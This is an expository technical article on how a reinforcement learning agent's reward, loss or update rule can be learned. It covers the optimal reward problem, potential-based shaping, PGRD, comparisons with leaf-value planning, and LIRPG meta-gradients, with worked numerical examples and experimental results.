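# Learning an Agent's Reward, Loss or Update Rule by Gradient and Meta-Learning

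## Why train an agent on a reward other than the designer's own?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn as much of a numerical reward as possible. Usually the designer judges the agent's performance by the same reward function that the learning algorithm uses, step by step, to change the agent's behaviour. But a designer can judge by one measure and train on another, and researchers have built algorithms that find the training signal automatically, adjusting it until the agents that learn from it score well on the designer's measure.

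The *outer objective*, also called the objective reward or extrinsic reward, is the measure the designer cares about. The *agent reward* is the signal the agent trains or plans on. A learned agent reward is called an *intrinsic reward*, whether it adds to the outer reward or replaces it. The term comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues concluded that no firm computational feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward, and that they differ by degree in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to success.

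### Environments, policies and returns

The environment is everything the agent interacts with. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, that makes later reward count for less. At each step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some step onward:

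$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A state's value is the return the agent can expect from that state. A Q-value is the return it can expect after taking a particular action in that state. Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps running estimates of the Q-values and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

Policy gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust $\theta$ directly. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which $J$ rises fastest:

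$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Following this gradient makes each action the agent took more probable, in proportion to the return that followed it. The agent can estimate the gradient by acting and averaging, without knowing how the environment works. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain $\theta$. The reward enters only through $G_t$, as a weight on each action, so changing the reward changes every update the agent makes.

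### The optimal reward problem

Write the agent reward as $R(\cdot\,;\eta)$, where $\eta$ stands for its own parameters: a few weights on hand-chosen features, the entries of a table, or a neural network. Put an agent $G$ with this reward into an environment $M$ for one *lifetime*, a whole training run from a fresh start. The result is a history $h$ of everything the agent observed and did. The designer scores that history with the outer return $U_O(h)$. The optimal reward problem is to choose

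$$\eta^* = \arg\max_{\eta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_O(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R(\cdot\,;\eta))\rangle\,\big]$$

The agent's reward affects the score only through the behaviour it produces. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) posed the problem in evolutionary terms, with a fitness score averaged over a distribution of environments. The version above, for a single environment, comes from Sorg's doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011). The two are equivalent because a distribution of environments can be treated as a single environment that randomly selects one of them at the start.

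If the candidate rewards include the outer reward, training on the best candidate does at least as well as training on the outer reward. This guarantee applies to the exact solution, and a search that picks a good candidate using noisy estimates may do worse.

All of this takes the outer objective as correct, and Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the more familiar worry that the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates them. In that case the gap between the two rewards is an error, rather than the design choice it is here.

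### A forager that cannot plan far enough

Training an agent on a different reward can help, but it is not obvious why. Sorg concedes that an agent that is bad at maximising the designer's reward will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too. A small example shows where the help can come from.

The environment is a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The outer reward is 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise. The agent plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, adding up the reward along every possible path and taking the first step of the best one. From the worst positions, it needs to look eight steps ahead to reach any reward. Suppose it looks only three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away. Every path then totals zero, so all actions tie and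 the agent moves at random. More experience does not fix this, because the agent still looks only three steps ahead, however well it knows the grid.

Sorg added a second term to the reward, equal to $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. The term is large for actions the agent has not taken recently, and even a short look-ahead includes it, so the agent explores systematically until a worm comes within range. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg searched for the best weighting of the two terms and then ran 200 trials of 200,000 steps. At depths 1 to 7, the agent did clearly better with the tuned reward than with the outer reward alone, in some cases matching or beating an agent that looked two steps further ahead on the outer reward. The tuned reward could not help at depth 0, where the agent acts at random whatever its reward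 is, or from depth 8 upward, where it already plans perfectly.

A variant gave the agent unlimited planning depth but let it observe the worm only when they shared a location. Its learned model treated each observation as the full state, so with the outer reward the agent kept returning to the same location. It ate roughly one worm per 116,000 steps, compared with one per 167 for random movement. With the tuned reward, which put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the recency term, it ate one every 13 steps. An agent that correctly tracked the worm's possible locations ate one every 9 steps.

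A short lifetime is a similar limit. In another of Sorg's grid worlds, a fish is worth 1.0 and a worm 0.04, but to catch a fish the agent must pick up a worm, carry it around several barriers without eating it, and use it as bait. Sorg ran Q-learning agents with lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward at each length. With lifetimes of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, an agent has time to learn to fish but not enough to benefit from it, and the best reward strongly rewarded worms and strongly penalized fish, reversing the designer's ranking. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward was positive for fish and negative for worms. Agents trained on the designer's reward, even with the best constant added, switched to fish only when their lifetimes reached around 40,000 steps.

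Sorg's experiments establish that the effect exists but give little evidence of its size elsewhere, because the environments are tiny and Sorg chose the reward terms after working out by hand what was wrong with each agent. A designer could instead improve the agent. An agent with no limits does as well as any agent can when trained on the outer reward, and reward design has less to offer as computing power grows. Sorg's answer is that the real world is too large to model or learn exactly. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a designer in a given case should work next on the reward or the planner.

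### Keeping the best policy, or changing it on purpose

Designers added supplementary rewards to make tasks easier to learn long before anyone formulated the optimal reward problem. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) traces this practice, called reward shaping, to animal training. Reward shaping easily goes wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away, and the cyclist rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), show the same failure with only a few states. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward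 therefore earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going round forever earns more than reaching the goal.

The repair is to make the agent hand the bonus back when it retreats. Assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to the reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the environment. Shaping changes the optimal Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ from $Q^*(s,a)$ to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in that state, the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

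Potential-based shaping changes the course of learning but not which policies are optimal. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner receiving shaped rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values already include the potential. Shaping can therefore speed up learning, but the benefit depends on the initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the ideal potential, each state's optimal value, on a 25 × 25 grid. Agents with initial Q-values of 0 converged quickly, but those starting at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. The potential must also be zero wherever an episode ends, because no later step can cancel the bonus.

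The theorem applies to an agent that can reach the optimal policy, which the shortsighted forager cannot do. Sorg proved that for agents like the forager, potential-based rewards are a strictly narrower class than rewards in general. The potentials along any path cancel except at the two ends, so two paths with the same start and finish get the same total adjustment. A general reward can adjust them differently, which matters when the problem is in the middle of the path. One of Sorg's grids contains a dark room of two cells that the agent's location sensor cannot distinguish. With the outer reward, the agent went in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other side now and then, and earned 0.0138 per step. The best reward Sorg found heavily penalised places where the agent's model predicted badly. With that reward, the agent avoided the room and earned 0.0895 per step, against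 0.0903 for the best possible policy that stays out of the room.

A reward without the potential form fits one agent with one set of limits, and it can mislead the agent if those limits change. For example, the reward that is best for a 25,000-step lifetime would keep an agent on worms through a 50,000-step one.

### Two loops, and three things to tune

To score one candidate reward, Singh, Lewis and Barto sampled an environment, reset the agent's Q-values to nearly zero, let the agent learn on the candidate reward for a lifetime, and recorded its fitness. They repeated this over many environments and averaged the fitness. The procedure has two nested loops. In the *inner loop*, a single agent learns or plans with the current reward. The *outer loop* changes the reward according to how well the inner loop's agents do on the outer objective.

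The outer and inner loops learn different things. In one of the 2009 experiments, food and water sat in randomly chosen corners of a grid, different for each agent. Only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best of 3,240 candidate rewards penalised thirst, as did every other candidate that beat the best reward based on eating alone. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. A penalty of 0.04 worked best, and some rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent ate too seldom. The outer loop built into the reward the need for water, which is the same in every environment, while each agent had to learn where the water was.

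The outer loop need not stop at the reward. It can tune any part of the process that turns experience into behaviour.

| What the outer loop tunes | What $\eta$ specifies | What the designer still fixes |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | The number the agent receives at each step | The whole learning algorithm that responds to it |
| The loss | A function of the agent's experience whose gradient updates $\theta$ | The use of gradient steps, and usually what the agent's network predicts |
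| The update rule | The full recipe from experience to parameter changes, including what the agent learns to predict | The outer objective, the training environments and the general form of the rule |

Each row of the table includes the one above it. For a policy gradient agent, a new reward changes the weights $G_t$ in a loss whose form is fixed. A learned loss can change the form as well, and following the gradient of a loss is one of many update rules. Further down the table, the designer has less to get right by hand, but the outer loop has a larger space to search.

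Early searches for a good reward function took a lot of computation. The 2009 experiments tried every reward on a coarse grid, 3,240 candidates in one domain and 54,000 in another. Exhaustive search becomes infeasible as parameters multiply, since ten values for each of ten parameters make ten billion candidates. Evolutionary methods avoid trying every candidate. Elfwing and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to select shaping rewards in 2008, and in 2010 *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* applied genetic programming, which breeds and mutates small programs, to reward functions more generally. Also in 2010, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, introduced Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), which adjusts the reward parameters $\eta$ by gradient while the agent acts. Planning turns a reward function into behaviour, so the reward's parameters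 are also parameters of the policy, and PGRD can take the policy gradient with respect to $\eta$ just as it is taken with respect to $\theta$. Later methods use a more complex approach, obtaining a gradient for $\eta$ by differentiating through the agent's own learning updates.

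## How can a planning agent improve its reward while it acts?

Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD) adjusts a single reward function slightly after every step of one lifetime, whereas the earlier searches scored every candidate on fresh lifetimes. Sorg and colleagues could do this because planning is a fixed calculation, so a program can compute how a small change in one reward weight would change the probability of each action.

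### One step of PGRD

The agent has a model $T(o' \mid o,a)$, which gives the probability of observing $o'$ after taking action $a$ on observation $o$. The model may be wrong. The agent reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(o,a;\eta) = \eta^\top \phi(o,a)$. A feature can be an indicator that equals 1 for one observation-action pair and 0 otherwise, or it can depend on the agent's history, like the forager's recency term.

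At each step the agent plans to some depth $d$, scoring every available action by

$$Q^d(o,a) = R(o,a;\eta) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \max_b Q^{d-1}(o',b), \qquad Q^0(o,a) = R(o,a;\eta)$$

At depth 0 the score is just the immediate agent reward for the action, and each extra level adds one more step of predicted reward. (Sorg's earlier forager experiments counted one higher, so depth 0 there meant no reward in view at all.) The agent then picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more probable:

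$$\pi_\eta(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{\tau Q^d(o,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau Q^d(o,b)}}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. An agent that always took the top-scoring action would give no useful gradient, because a tiny change in $\eta$ would usually leave its choice the same.

After acting, the agent receives the outer reward $r_{t+1}$ and makes two updates:

$$z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + \nabla_\eta \log \pi_\eta(a_t \mid o_t), \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \eta_t + \alpha\,(r_{t+1} z_{t+1} - \lambda \eta_t)$$

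The vector $z$ is called an eligibility trace. Each step adds to it the direction in $\eta$ that makes the latest action more probable, and the factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the older terms. When a positive outer reward arrives, PGRD moves $\eta$ along the trace, which makes recent actions more probable, the latest ones most of all. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero to keep them bounded. The outer reward enters the update only as $r_{t+1}$, so PGRD would also optimize a badly chosen outer objective.

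### The gradient through the plan

Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla_\eta \log \pi_\eta(a \mid o) = \tau\Big[\nabla_\eta Q^d(o,a) - \sum_b \pi_\eta(b \mid o)\, \nabla_\eta Q^d(o,b)\Big]$$

The subtracted sum is the average gradient over all actions, weighted by each action's probability. The 2010 paper omits the weight $\pi_\eta(b \mid o)$ from its formula, but Sorg's thesis includes it. Without the weight, the update can point the wrong way, as the example below shows.

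That leaves the gradient of $Q^d$, which has to pass through the maximum in the planning formula. A sufficiently small change in $\eta$ does not change which action has the highest score unless two actions tie exactly. The derivative of the maximum is therefore the derivative of the winning action's score. Writing $b^*(o')$ for the winning action at $o'$, this gives

$$\nabla_\eta Q^d(o,a) = \nabla_\eta R(o,a;\eta) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \nabla_\eta Q^{d-1}(o', b^*(o'))$$

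with $\nabla_\eta Q^0 = \nabla_\eta R$. The recursion comes from work by Neu and Szepesvári in 2007. For a weighted sum of features, $\nabla_\eta R$ is just $\phi$, so $\nabla_\eta Q^d(o,a)$ is the discounted total of the features that the agent expects to meet if it starts with $a$ and then follows its plan. At an exact tie, any of the winners gives a usable gradient.

The recursion has the same structure as planning, so the agent can do both in one pass by storing a vector wherever planning stores a single number. The extra computation grows in proportion to the number of reward weights. The computation for planning grows exponentially with depth if the agent builds the full tree of possibilities.

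Suppose an agent at a junction can go left or right. It plans to depth 1 with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, and its reward is a single recency feature with weight $\eta = 1$. The feature equals 0.5 for both moves. The best next action has a feature value of 0 after going left and 0.8 after going right. The gradient of $Q$ with respect to $\eta$ is 0.5 for left and $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$ for right. Because $\eta = 1$, these are also the scores, and the softmax gives right a probability of about 0.60.

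The agent goes right. The average gradient is $0.60 \times 0.9 + 0.40 \times 0.5 = 0.74$, so the trace becomes $0.9 - 0.74 = 0.16$. There is no outer reward yet, so $\eta$ does not change. Suppose all actions have equal gradients at the next step, so they add nothing to the trace, and it decays to 0.144 with $\beta = 0.9$. The agent then finds a worm and receives an outer reward of 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$, $\eta$ rises to 1.072, and at the same junction the agent would go right 60.6% of the time instead of 59.9%.

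Without the probability weights, the subtracted sum would be $0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4$. The trace would be −0.5 after going right and −0.9 after going left, so the reward from a worm would lower $\eta$ whichever way the agent went.

### What the theorems guarantee

At planning depth 0, PGRD does not use the model and is the same algorithm as OLPOMDP, a policy gradient method that Bartlett and Baxter published in 2000 for partially observable environments. Its rewards are then just scores for actions. At greater depths, the agent plans with these rewards to choose its actions.

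A planner with a bad model might seem to put some policies out of reach. Sorg and colleagues proved that it does not, provided the reward is a table with a separate entry for every observation and action. Take any scores $C(o,a)$ that a depth-0 agent could use to choose its actions, and set

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \max_{a'} C(o',a')$$

An agent that plans without a depth limit computes the $Q^*$ that satisfies $Q^*(o,a) = R(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(o',a')$. The scores $C$ satisfy this equation, and for $\gamma < 1$ it has only one solution, so the planner computes exactly $C$, whatever $T$ predicts.

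At the junction, suppose that right is the better move, so the target scores are 1 for right and 0 for left. The model wrongly predicts that right leads to a place whose best score is 4, and correctly predicts that left leads to one whose best score is 0. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the construction gives right a reward of $1 - 0.5 \times 4 = -1$ and left a reward of 0. The planner then adds $0.5 \times 4$ for right and 0 for left, which recovers the target scores.

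So the reward penalizes the better move only to cancel the model's mistake. If the designer now corrects the model, so that right leads to a place whose best score is 1, the planner computes $-1 + 0.5 = -0.5$ for right, and the agent prefers left. A full reward table can encode any policy, but only one combination of planner and model will decode it correctly. Such a reward need not resemble anything the designer would call a goal.

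Sorg used the theorem to argue that choosing a reward is as general as choosing the agent's whole program, since for any behaviour there is a reward that produces it. But this also means that a reward stored as a table may have no advantage over storing the policy directly.

Sorg and colleagues proved that $\eta$ converges with probability 1 to a stable equilibrium of an approximate gradient, which is close to the true gradient when $\beta$ is close to 1. This equilibrium will typically be a local optimum of the outer return. The proof assumes a fixed model, a positive $\lambda$, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and long-run behaviour that does not depend on where the agent starts. It also assumes that the agent never encounters an exact tie. The experiments test PGRD outside these conditions, because they used a constant step size and $\lambda = 0$, and in two of them the agent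 learned its model while acting.

### Four experiments

In each experiment, Sorg and colleagues compared PGRD with the same agent running on a fixed reward. The agent reward started equal to the outer reward, except in the wrong-model experiment. In the foraging experiments, they tried a range of step sizes and six values of $\beta$ for each depth and reported the best combination. PGRD adapts the reward within one lifetime, but choosing its settings this way required many lifetimes.

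The first experiment used the foraging grid with three dead-end corridors, and moves failed a tenth of the time. The agent could see the worm and learned its model from experience, and the model became quite accurate within about 1,500 steps. Planning depths ran from 0 to 6, and a depth of 6 is enough to reach any worm. Results are averaged over 130 trials of 5,000 steps. Agents that adapted a table of 324 reward entries approached the best possible return at every depth, and deeper planners did so sooner. Adapting the reward brought no gain at depth 6, but at every lower depth an adapting agent clearly beat the same agent with a fixed reward, even though both were learning the model.

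Sorg and colleagues also tried a compact reward with four features: the outer reward, a constant, and two recency terms. At planning depths 3 to 5, agents with the compact reward reached the best return faster than agents with the table. At depths below 3 their final return was lower, and at depth 0 they did poorly. A recency term can make a neglected corridor attractive, but the planner has to look far enough ahead to find the entrance. The table needs more experience because the agent must learn each entry separately, but it can compensate for any planning depth.

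The second experiment gave the agent a wrong model, in which the walls between the corridors did not exist. Over 36 trials, learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. Agents of every depth eventually reached the best return with the full table, as the theorem allows. But deeper planners took longer, and the depth-0 agent, which ignored the model, learned fastest. Sorg and colleagues also had to start the table near zero, because starting from the outer reward made the agent explore too poorly to learn.

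In the third experiment, averaged over 260 trials, the agent could see the worm only when standing on it, as with Sorg's earlier forager. The learned model did not account for this limit and predicted worms at every corridor end, at the rate the agent had found them there. With a fixed reward, planning on this model did worse than not planning. With the recency features, PGRD helped a little at depth 0 and a great deal at greater depths. Sorg reports in the thesis that agents with table rewards performed poorly, because their reward depended only on the current observation, which does not show where the agent has already looked.

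The last experiment used Acrobot, a standard test in which a two-link arm hangs from a fixed shoulder and the agent applies torque at the elbow. The outer reward is 1 whenever the tip reaches one arm's length above the shoulder. The agent had a perfect model but could not plan far enough to find the best action in any state. Over 80 trials, PGRD at depth 6 with 13 features outperformed OLPOMDP, and both outperformed agents with a fixed reward. Adding a planner to policy gradient therefore helped when the model was good. Planning on a wrong model slowed learning in the second experiment, but in the third, planning still helped once PGRD could adapt the recency weights.

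### Rewards against values at the end of the plan

The usual remedy for a planner that cannot look far enough ahead is to add an estimate of future value to the last state of each planned path. The idea dates to Shannon's 1950 work on chess, and Sorg calls the estimate a leaf-evaluation heuristic. Sorg, Singh and Lewis compared it with reward design in 2011, and Sorg extended the comparison in the thesis. Adding a value $L$ at the end of each path ranks the paths exactly as potential-based shaping does with $L$ as the potential. Unlike a general reward, leaf values and shaping therefore cannot treat two paths to the same state differently.

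That extra freedom does not help a planner whose only fault is its limited depth, because the true optimal value of the last state makes up exactly for the missing future, and no reward can improve on that. The freedom matters when the planner makes mistakes earlier in the path, as UCT does. Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced this widely used planner in 2006. It simulates a fixed number of possible futures, or trajectories, from the current state. Within them it favours actions that have scored well so far but also tries ones it has tried less often, and it scores each first action by the average return of the trajectories that began with it. The early trajectories include many bad moves, which distort the averages.

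Sorg tuned rewards for UCT with a gradient computed by averaging features along the simulated trajectories. This method ignores the reward's effect on which trajectories UCT simulates, so it is an approximation and lacks the convergence guarantee.

On a 5 × 5 maze with eight pits, UCT agents with general rewards came close to optimal behaviour at every planning depth tested, up to 15 steps. Leaf values helped less as the depth grew. Even the exact optimal value worked poorly as a leaf value when the planner was inaccurate. With a simpler planner that sampled only two outcomes for each action, an agent that used the optimal value at the leaves performed better at a depth of one step than at three.

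In Othello, Sorg gave rewards and leaf values the same 64 features, one for each square of the board, and trained agents against a fixed UCT opponent. The general reward had no advantage when agents looked two moves ahead, but it beat every leaf value when they looked 16 moves ahead. At 32 moves, the best reward and the best leaf value were statistically indistinguishable, perhaps because 100 trajectories were too few for such long plans. The advantage of rewards over leaf values therefore depends on the planner's settings.

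### Whether the computing time is better spent on planning

All these comparisons hold the planner fixed and leave out the computing time spent finding the reward, which could go to deeper planning instead. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call it weak mitigation when a reward exists that improves the agent. They call it strong mitigation when an agent that spends part of its computing time looking for a reward does better than one that spends all of the same time on planning.

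They tested this with two nested programs, an actor that plans and a critic that monitors the outer reward and sets the actor's reward. The critic could be PGRD, or a simpler algorithm that tried a fixed list of rewards and favoured those that did well. They plotted performance against computing time per decision.

On a small foraging grid, agents that learned a reward did better than agents that planned deeper on the outer reward when each decision had less than about 0.22 milliseconds. With more time, planning deeper was better, and at depth 11 it was optimal. With UCT planners on a larger grid, planning deeper became better at about 8 milliseconds. When the agent also had to learn its model, learning a reward was better at every setting tested, partly because the learned reward encouraged exploration that improved the model.

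Sometimes no single reward is good enough. In a taxi task, where the agent collects a passenger and delivers them to one of four places, a critic that picked one reward for all situations did badly. Another critic used Q-learning to choose among 36 rewards according to the situation, in effect setting subgoals, and it did best when decision time was below about 4 milliseconds. This second critic failed when the actor was also learning its model, and Bratman and colleagues suspected that the actor's changing behaviour disrupted the critic's learning.

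The small environments were built to suit the kinds of reward being tested, so the Othello result is more informative. Over 12 trials of 30,000 games each, agents running PGRD needed up to nearly twice as much time per decision as UCT agents with the same depth and number of trajectories. But at equal time per decision, they played better than agents that spent all their time on planning.

### A bonus learned from the screen

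All of this work used hand-chosen reward features. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) replaced them with a neural network that took the last four frames of an Atari game and produced a bonus for each action. The agent planned with UCT, using the game emulator as its model and the sum of this bonus and the change in game score as its reward. It simulated 100 trajectories of 100 frames for each decision.

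The original PGRD update gave such noisy gradient estimates that the network's weights could diverge. Guo and colleagues therefore subtracted a running average of the outer reward from each reward before multiplying by the trace, so that the weights changed only when outcomes were better or worse than usual. On each game, they trained the bonus for up to 5,000 episodes or a million steps, then froze it and played 20 test episodes.

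The learned bonus significantly improved mean scores on 18 of 25 games. Computing it raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, so Guo and colleagues also tested UCT without a bonus but with either double the depth or double the number of trajectories. Both versions took slightly longer than UCT with the bonus. The learned bonus beat the better of the two on 15 of the 18 games.

| Game | Score only | Learned bonus | Score only, twice the depth | Score only, twice the trajectories |
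|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 22,755 |
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 4,456 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 | 79 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 77,211 |
| UpNDown | 127,515 | 103,351 | 109,083 | 144,410 |

In the examples that Guo and colleagues examined, the bonus was negative for moves that led to trouble further ahead than the planner looked. In Q*Bert, an agent that steps off the pyramid loses a life only many steps later, and the score does not change. The bonus was negative for stepping off and positive for the other moves. In Ms. Pac-Man, it was negative for continuing towards an enemy.

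These comparisons include the time per decision but not the training games, so they do not meet Bratman and colleagues' standard for strong mitigation. Guo and colleagues also chose the network's learning rate by its results on Ms. Pac-Man and Q*Bert, two of the games they then reported. The outer reward used in training was the sign of each score change, +1 or −1, while the table gives full scores. Training therefore tuned the bonus for how often the agent scored, which also raised the total score in most games.

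### When the agent learns instead of planning

PGRD's gradient is manageable because the agent replans at every step from the current reward. The gradient is harder to compute for an agent that learns Q-values, because its choices depend on every reward it has received so far. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) derived it for an agent using SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. The method lets the agent learn for a whole lifetime on a fixed reward and records what happened. It then works backwards from the last step to the first, applying the chain rule to each Q-value update, to find how each reward entry affected the agent's total fitness. The reward is updated once per lifetime.

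In a grid of three rooms with a fixed goal, 25 such changes turned a random negative reward into one that performed as well as shaping with the optimal value function as the potential. Dabney and Barto also tried the optimal value function itself as the reward, which did no better than the random reward. Their records of where the agent went suggest that it looped through rewarding states instead of going to the goal, like the circling cyclist.

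On the hunger and thirst task from the 2009 experiments, the gradient method found a reward almost as good as the one from exhaustive search, in minutes rather than hours. In a related task, where the agent had to open boxes to get food, the gradient method earned a total fitness of 13,833, against 13,374 for the best reward from exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple hand-made one. It learned very quickly in some versions of the environment and failed in others, which gave it the highest total over the lifetime, although its average fitness late in the lifetime was lower than that of the other two.

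The gradients still tended to blow up or vanish as they passed back through the updates, and a lifetime in which the agent earned no fitness gave no gradient. In the hunger and thirst task, Dabney and Barto handled such lifetimes by randomly lowering the reward, especially for the actions the agent had repeated most, so that the next agent would try something else.

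## How can a reward be tuned through the learning it causes?

Dabney and Barto traced a reward's effect through a whole lifetime of learning, whereas Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, traced it through a single update. After the agent takes one policy gradient step, their algorithm, LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), computes how a slightly different reward would have changed that step. LIRPG updates both the policy and the reward within one lifetime.

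### The chain rule through one policy step

The agent trains on the outer reward $r_t$ plus a learned reward $R(s,a;\eta)$, which a neural network computes from the state and the action. A constant $\kappa$ sets the weight of the learned part. The return that drives the policy is

$$G_t^{\text{mix}} = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t}\big[r_i + \kappa R(s_i,a_i;\eta)\big]$$

and the agent takes an ordinary policy gradient step of size $\alpha$. For one time step of the episode, this is

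$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, G_t^{\text{mix}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The designer cares about $J_{\text{out}}(\theta')$, the expected outer return of the updated policy. The reward parameters $\eta$ affect it only through $\theta'$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J_{\text{out}}(\theta') = \Big(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{out}}(\theta')$$

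Most of the policy step does not contain $\eta$. The outer rewards do not depend on it, and LIRPG treats the old $\theta$ as a constant, although earlier values of $\eta$ helped to produce it. Only the learned part of the return remains, and multiplying out gives

$$\nabla_\eta J_{\text{out}}(\theta') = \alpha\kappa\,\big[\nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{out}}(\theta') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t}\, \nabla_\eta R(s_i,a_i;\eta)$$

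The product in square brackets is a single number, which is positive if making $a_t$ a little more probable would raise the outer return. LIRPG raises the learned rewards the agent collected from that step onward if the number is positive and lowers them if it is negative.

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{out}}$ describes the new policy, but the agent gathered its experience with the old one. Collecting a second batch with the new policy would double the amount of experience each round needs. Zheng and colleagues reuse the first batch and correct for the mismatch by importance sampling, which weights each action by how much more often the new policy would take it. An action that the new policy takes twice as often counts double. Since $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, the weighted policy gradient becomes

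$$\nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{out}} \approx G_t^{\text{out}}\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta'} \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $G_t^{\text{out}}$ is the return in outer reward alone. The weight corrects for the action at step $t$. It does not correct for the later actions the new policy would take or the other states it would reach, so the estimate is good only when the policy step is small. LIRPG then moves $\eta$ along the meta-gradient with step size $\beta$, and $\theta'$ becomes the starting point of the next round.

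### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a good action, with outer reward 1, and a bad action, with outer reward 0. One parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the good action, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Initially $\theta = 0$, so $p = 0.5$. The learned rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two actions both start at 0, and all step sizes are 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent trains only on the learned rewards.

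Averaged over the agent's choices, the policy step is

$$\theta' = \theta + p(1-p)(R_1 - R_2)$$

The two rewards are equal, so $\theta'$ stays at 0, but its derivatives with respect to them are $\partial\theta'/\partial R_1 = 0.25$ and $\partial\theta'/\partial R_2 = -0.25$. The expected outer reward is $p$, whose slope at $\theta' = 0$ is also 0.25. Multiplying these slopes gives a meta-gradient of +0.0625 for the good action's reward and −0.0625 for the other's. If the agent also trained on the outer reward, its step would take $\theta'$ to 0.25, where the slope of $p$ is 0.246, and the meta-gradient would be ±0.0615.

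After one round the gap between the learned rewards is 0.125, and the next policy step favours the good action. After 20 rounds the gap is 1.34 and the agent takes the good action 93% of the time. The gap widens every round because both factors in the meta-gradient are always positive for the good action. The growth slows only because the factors shrink as the policy becomes more deterministic. If the agent went back to $\theta = 0$ before every round, a larger gap would always be better and the learned rewards would grow without limit. Zheng and colleagues prevent this by passing the network's output through a tanh, which keeps every learned reward between −1 and 1.

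Adding the same constant to both learned rewards doesn't change the average update, which depends only on the difference $R_1 - R_2$, but it makes individual updates noisier. If the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts, however, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode.

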